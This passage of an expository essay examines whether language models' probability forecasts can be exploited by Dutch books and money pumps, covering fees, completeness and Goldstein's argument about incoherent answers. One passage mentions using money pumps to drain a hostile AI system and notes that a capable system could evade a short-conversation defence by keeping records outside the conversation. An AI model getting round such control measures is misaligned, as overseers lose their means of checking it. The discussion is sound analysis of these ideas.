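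By the duality result, L is at most c exactly when some coherent forecast lies within c of every answer. A 1% fee therefore protects a model if its answers can be made coherent by moving each one by at most one percentage point. For an event and its negation, the two answers can total anywhere from 98% to 102%. The combined error can be much larger when there are more answers. For example, a model could give each of 20 teams a 6% chance of winning the same league, for a total of 120%, and the bettor would only break even after the fee.

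A fixed fee works differently, because a bettor can overcome it with a larger stake. If the fee is 5 dollars for the whole set of bets and the guaranteed profit before the fee is 0.2% of the stake, any stake above 2,500 dollars makes money. Preference cycles have a similar threshold. If someone would pay 1 cent for each of three swaps, the money pump loses money when each round costs the bettor more than 3 cents.

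### Do agents that avoid exploitation maximise expected utility?

A long-running argument in AI safety implies much stronger pressure towards coherence. On this argument, anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited, and sufficiently capable AI systems will avoid exploitation, so they will maximise expected utility. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* cites Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley for critical discussion of this idea.

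The strongest support for the first step is Gustafsson's upfront pump, which works even on choosers who look ahead. Another design repeats any offer that the chooser rejects, but it works only if the chooser would still trust its own future rationality after making an irrational choice. The upfront pump doesn't need this assumption, because the trading ends as soon as the chooser pays. Gustafsson extends it to take more than $1,000,000 from someone with cyclic preferences.

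One objection is that the chooser might treat "A, after paying for it needlessly" as a different and worse outcome than "A, minus the fee". It could then refuse to pay without contradicting its stated preferences. Gustafsson answers that if we could split outcomes this finely without restriction, no series of choices would count as irrational. He counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other.

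He argues that money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, and that a close variant of a money pump supports continuity. His conclusion is about what rationality requires, so predicting whether an AI system will meet these conditions takes a further argument about its training and use.

Critics also point out that the famous theorems don't establish the first step, that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms can be exploited. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences meet the four axioms exactly when an expected utility function can represent them. It doesn't involve losing money. De Finetti's theorem does concern sure losses, but it restricts only probabilities, not preferences. Linking the axioms to exploitation requires money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions about how agents choose.

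The dispute centres on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between protecting a historic library (A) and protecting a rare meadow (B). If it were merely indifferent, a 10-dollar bonus on either side would settle the matter. If the bonus settles nothing, the agent has a gap in its preferences, which violates completeness. A bettor can try to use the gap in two steps:

1. The agent swaps A for B, which it doesn't consider worse.
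2. The agent swaps B for A minus 10 dollars, which it doesn't consider worse than B.

The agent is now 10 dollars worse off than if it had kept A. But it could have refused either swap without violating its preferences. It can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, it keeps B once it has given up A.

The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent looks ahead and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the rule excluded B because B is worse than A, and left only C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that every option ahead was worse than A, so it would never have given A up.

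The bonus test is a good answer to the reply that an agent always has to choose something, so its choices reveal a complete set of preferences. An agent that picks arbitrarily between A and B may go on picking arbitrarily after one of them improves.

A more serious reply is that the rule can forbid an option now because of an offer the agent turned down earlier. Gustafsson assumes that only the outcomes still within reach matter to a rational choice, in which case a rational agent can't follow the rule. But if earlier options can matter, an agent can keep incomplete preferences indefinitely without losing money to this kind of pump.

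Predicting behaviour only requires that an agent could follow the rule, whether or not philosophers would call it rational. But following the rule requires memory. A model that receives each offer in a new session has no record of what it has turned down, so it can accept both swaps. This fits Rabinowicz's view that exploitation depends on separate decisions.

### Goldstein's argument that language models stay exploitable

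Goldstein argues that making language models larger won't remove their incoherence, because they select likely text instead of calculating the value of each action. He grants that a model's token probabilities reflect a consistent view of the world, so that, for example, the model is exactly as likely to write "yes" when asked whether A is true as to write "no" when asked whether A is false. He then shows that its written answers can still be inconsistent.

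In his example, A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its probability among three coherent views of how likely they are. For each question, it gives the answer with the most support.

| Support | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Average answer | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The model's most likely answers about A and B come from the first view, but its most likely answer about "A or B" comes from the other two, which give the same answer and together have more weight than the first. If each ticket pays 100 dollars, the model will buy a ticket on A for 30 dollars and one on B for 40, and sell one on "A or B" for 30. It loses 40 dollars whatever happens. The bettor's guaranteed profit is 0.133 per unit staked, which is more than any ordinary trading fee. Uncertainty about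 rankings can produce a preference cycle in the same way.

The example shows that a model with coherent token probabilities can still write incoherent answers, but not that every language model must do so. If one view has more than half the support, it supplies the most likely answer to every question, and the answers are coherent. Several minority views can also agree closely enough to avoid any conflict. Goldstein states that the argument needs enough uncertainty and the right pattern of disagreement, so the "never" in his title is too strong.

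He expects models to be uncertain because human writing is varied and training penalises extreme predictions. But later training can reduce that variety. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B rarely changed its answers between rounds but was still incoherent. Much of its inconsistency therefore probably had some other source.

Averaging is also a simple way to repair the incoherence in Goldstein's example. A person unsure which of the three views was right would report the weighted average, and the averages in the last row are coherent. An operator could get close to those averages by sampling many answers to each question and taking the mean. This wouldn't help if the token probabilities were themselves inconsistent, as in Dragonevskiy's example of the two art critics.

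Goldstein accepts that a model can avoid exploitation within one conversation. Once it has written 30% for A and 40% for B, those answers are part of its context, and 70% becomes the natural continuation for "A or B". He therefore distinguishes the underlying model from the agent that may emerge in a single context. He suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a hostile AI system, and that shorter conversations might make models safer. That defence looks weak because a capable system could keep a record of its trades outside the conversation.

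Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether the norms of coherence apply to language models. According to Goldstein, they take a model's degrees of belief from its token probabilities, which could be coherent even if its written answers weren't. He objects that these probabilities don't guide action as beliefs do, because they select text without reference to any desire. The matter is simpler for a bettor, who can trade only at the prices the model offers.

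### Avoiding losses without becoming coherent

A model may be far from coherent even if no bettor it meets can profit from it, because those bettors have limits. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of at least 100 millimetres of rain, 48% for at least 99, 46% for at least 98, and so on down to 30% for at least 90. The probabilities should rise as the threshold falls, but here they fall too. A bettor who compares only neighbouring thresholds finds gaps of two points, worth 1% of the amount staked, and a 1% fee cancels that profit. Comparing the highest and lowest thresholds instead reveals a gap of 20 points, which leaves a 9% profit after the fee.

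Dragonevskiy proves that if each step in a chain of inferences can lower the probability by at most δ more than the premises justify, then n steps can lower it by at most nδ more than they justify. Here, ten steps of two points each add up to 20 points. If bettors check only short inferences, a model can still have large errors over long ones.

A model's owner who loses money on one inconsistency may fix only that one and create another. Suppose the model gives a party a 30% chance of a landslide, 30% of a narrow win, 50% of any win and 50% of no win. If the owner raises "any win" to 60% to match the sum of the first two, the chances of winning and not winning now add up to 110%, an inconsistency that is easier to find than the first.

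Goldstein considers a more systematic fix, in which the model answers some basic questions first and its other answers must be consistent with those. If it has answered no to both A and B, it must also answer no to "A or B", even if yes has the higher token probability. He leaves open whether this can work across a whole language, and expects it to make the model worse at predicting text.

An owner could place a simple program between the model and its customers. Before each trade, the program would check whether the new bet, combined with those already held, would guarantee a loss, and refuse it if so. If the model that gave two rival parties a 60% chance each had already paid 60 cents for a ticket on one, the program would let it pay at most 40 cents for a ticket on the other. The forecasts would remain just as inconsistent, so the program would not protect anyone who relied on them without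 betting.

Training can also teach a model to avoid committing to an answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that when OpenForecaster's reward left out the bonus for correct answers, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, compared with 4% when the bonus was included. Such answers give a bettor little to exploit, but they are also of little use to someone who wants a forecast.

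A model can quote a wide spread, buying at one price and selling at a higher one, as dealers usually do. It then avoids a sure loss exactly when at least one coherent forecast fits inside all its price ranges, a result Dragonevskiy takes from the statistician Peter Walley. For example, a model whose central estimates are 60% for an event and 60% for its negation could buy each ticket at 50 cents and sell it at 70. A bettor who sold it both tickets would collect 1 dollar and owe 1 dollar, making no profit.

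The duality result shows that the nearest coherent forecast lies within L of every answer, so a model is always protected if it buys at L below each estimate and sells at L above. For a 1-dollar ticket, GPT-OSS-120B would need an average of about a fifth of a cent on either side of its estimate. Mistral Small 3.2 would need about 20 cents, so it would typically buy at 30 cents and sell at 70 when its estimate was 50%.

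A model can quote wide price ranges and still be incoherent. If it quotes 60 to 90 cents for both an event and its negation, no coherent forecast fits inside those ranges, because even the lowest prices add up to 1.20 dollars. A model that quotes 0 to 100 cents for everything can never lose money, but its prices give no information about the world.

Competition could restore some of the pressure to be consistent, because customers will prefer a dealer with narrower spreads, and a dealer can narrow them safely only if its estimates become more consistent. Dragonevskiy proposes training models to quote ranges on the same principle. The training would reward narrow ranges, while bettors would penalize ranges narrower than the evidence supports. He conjectures that the width would come to match the model's real uncertainty, but has not yet tested this.
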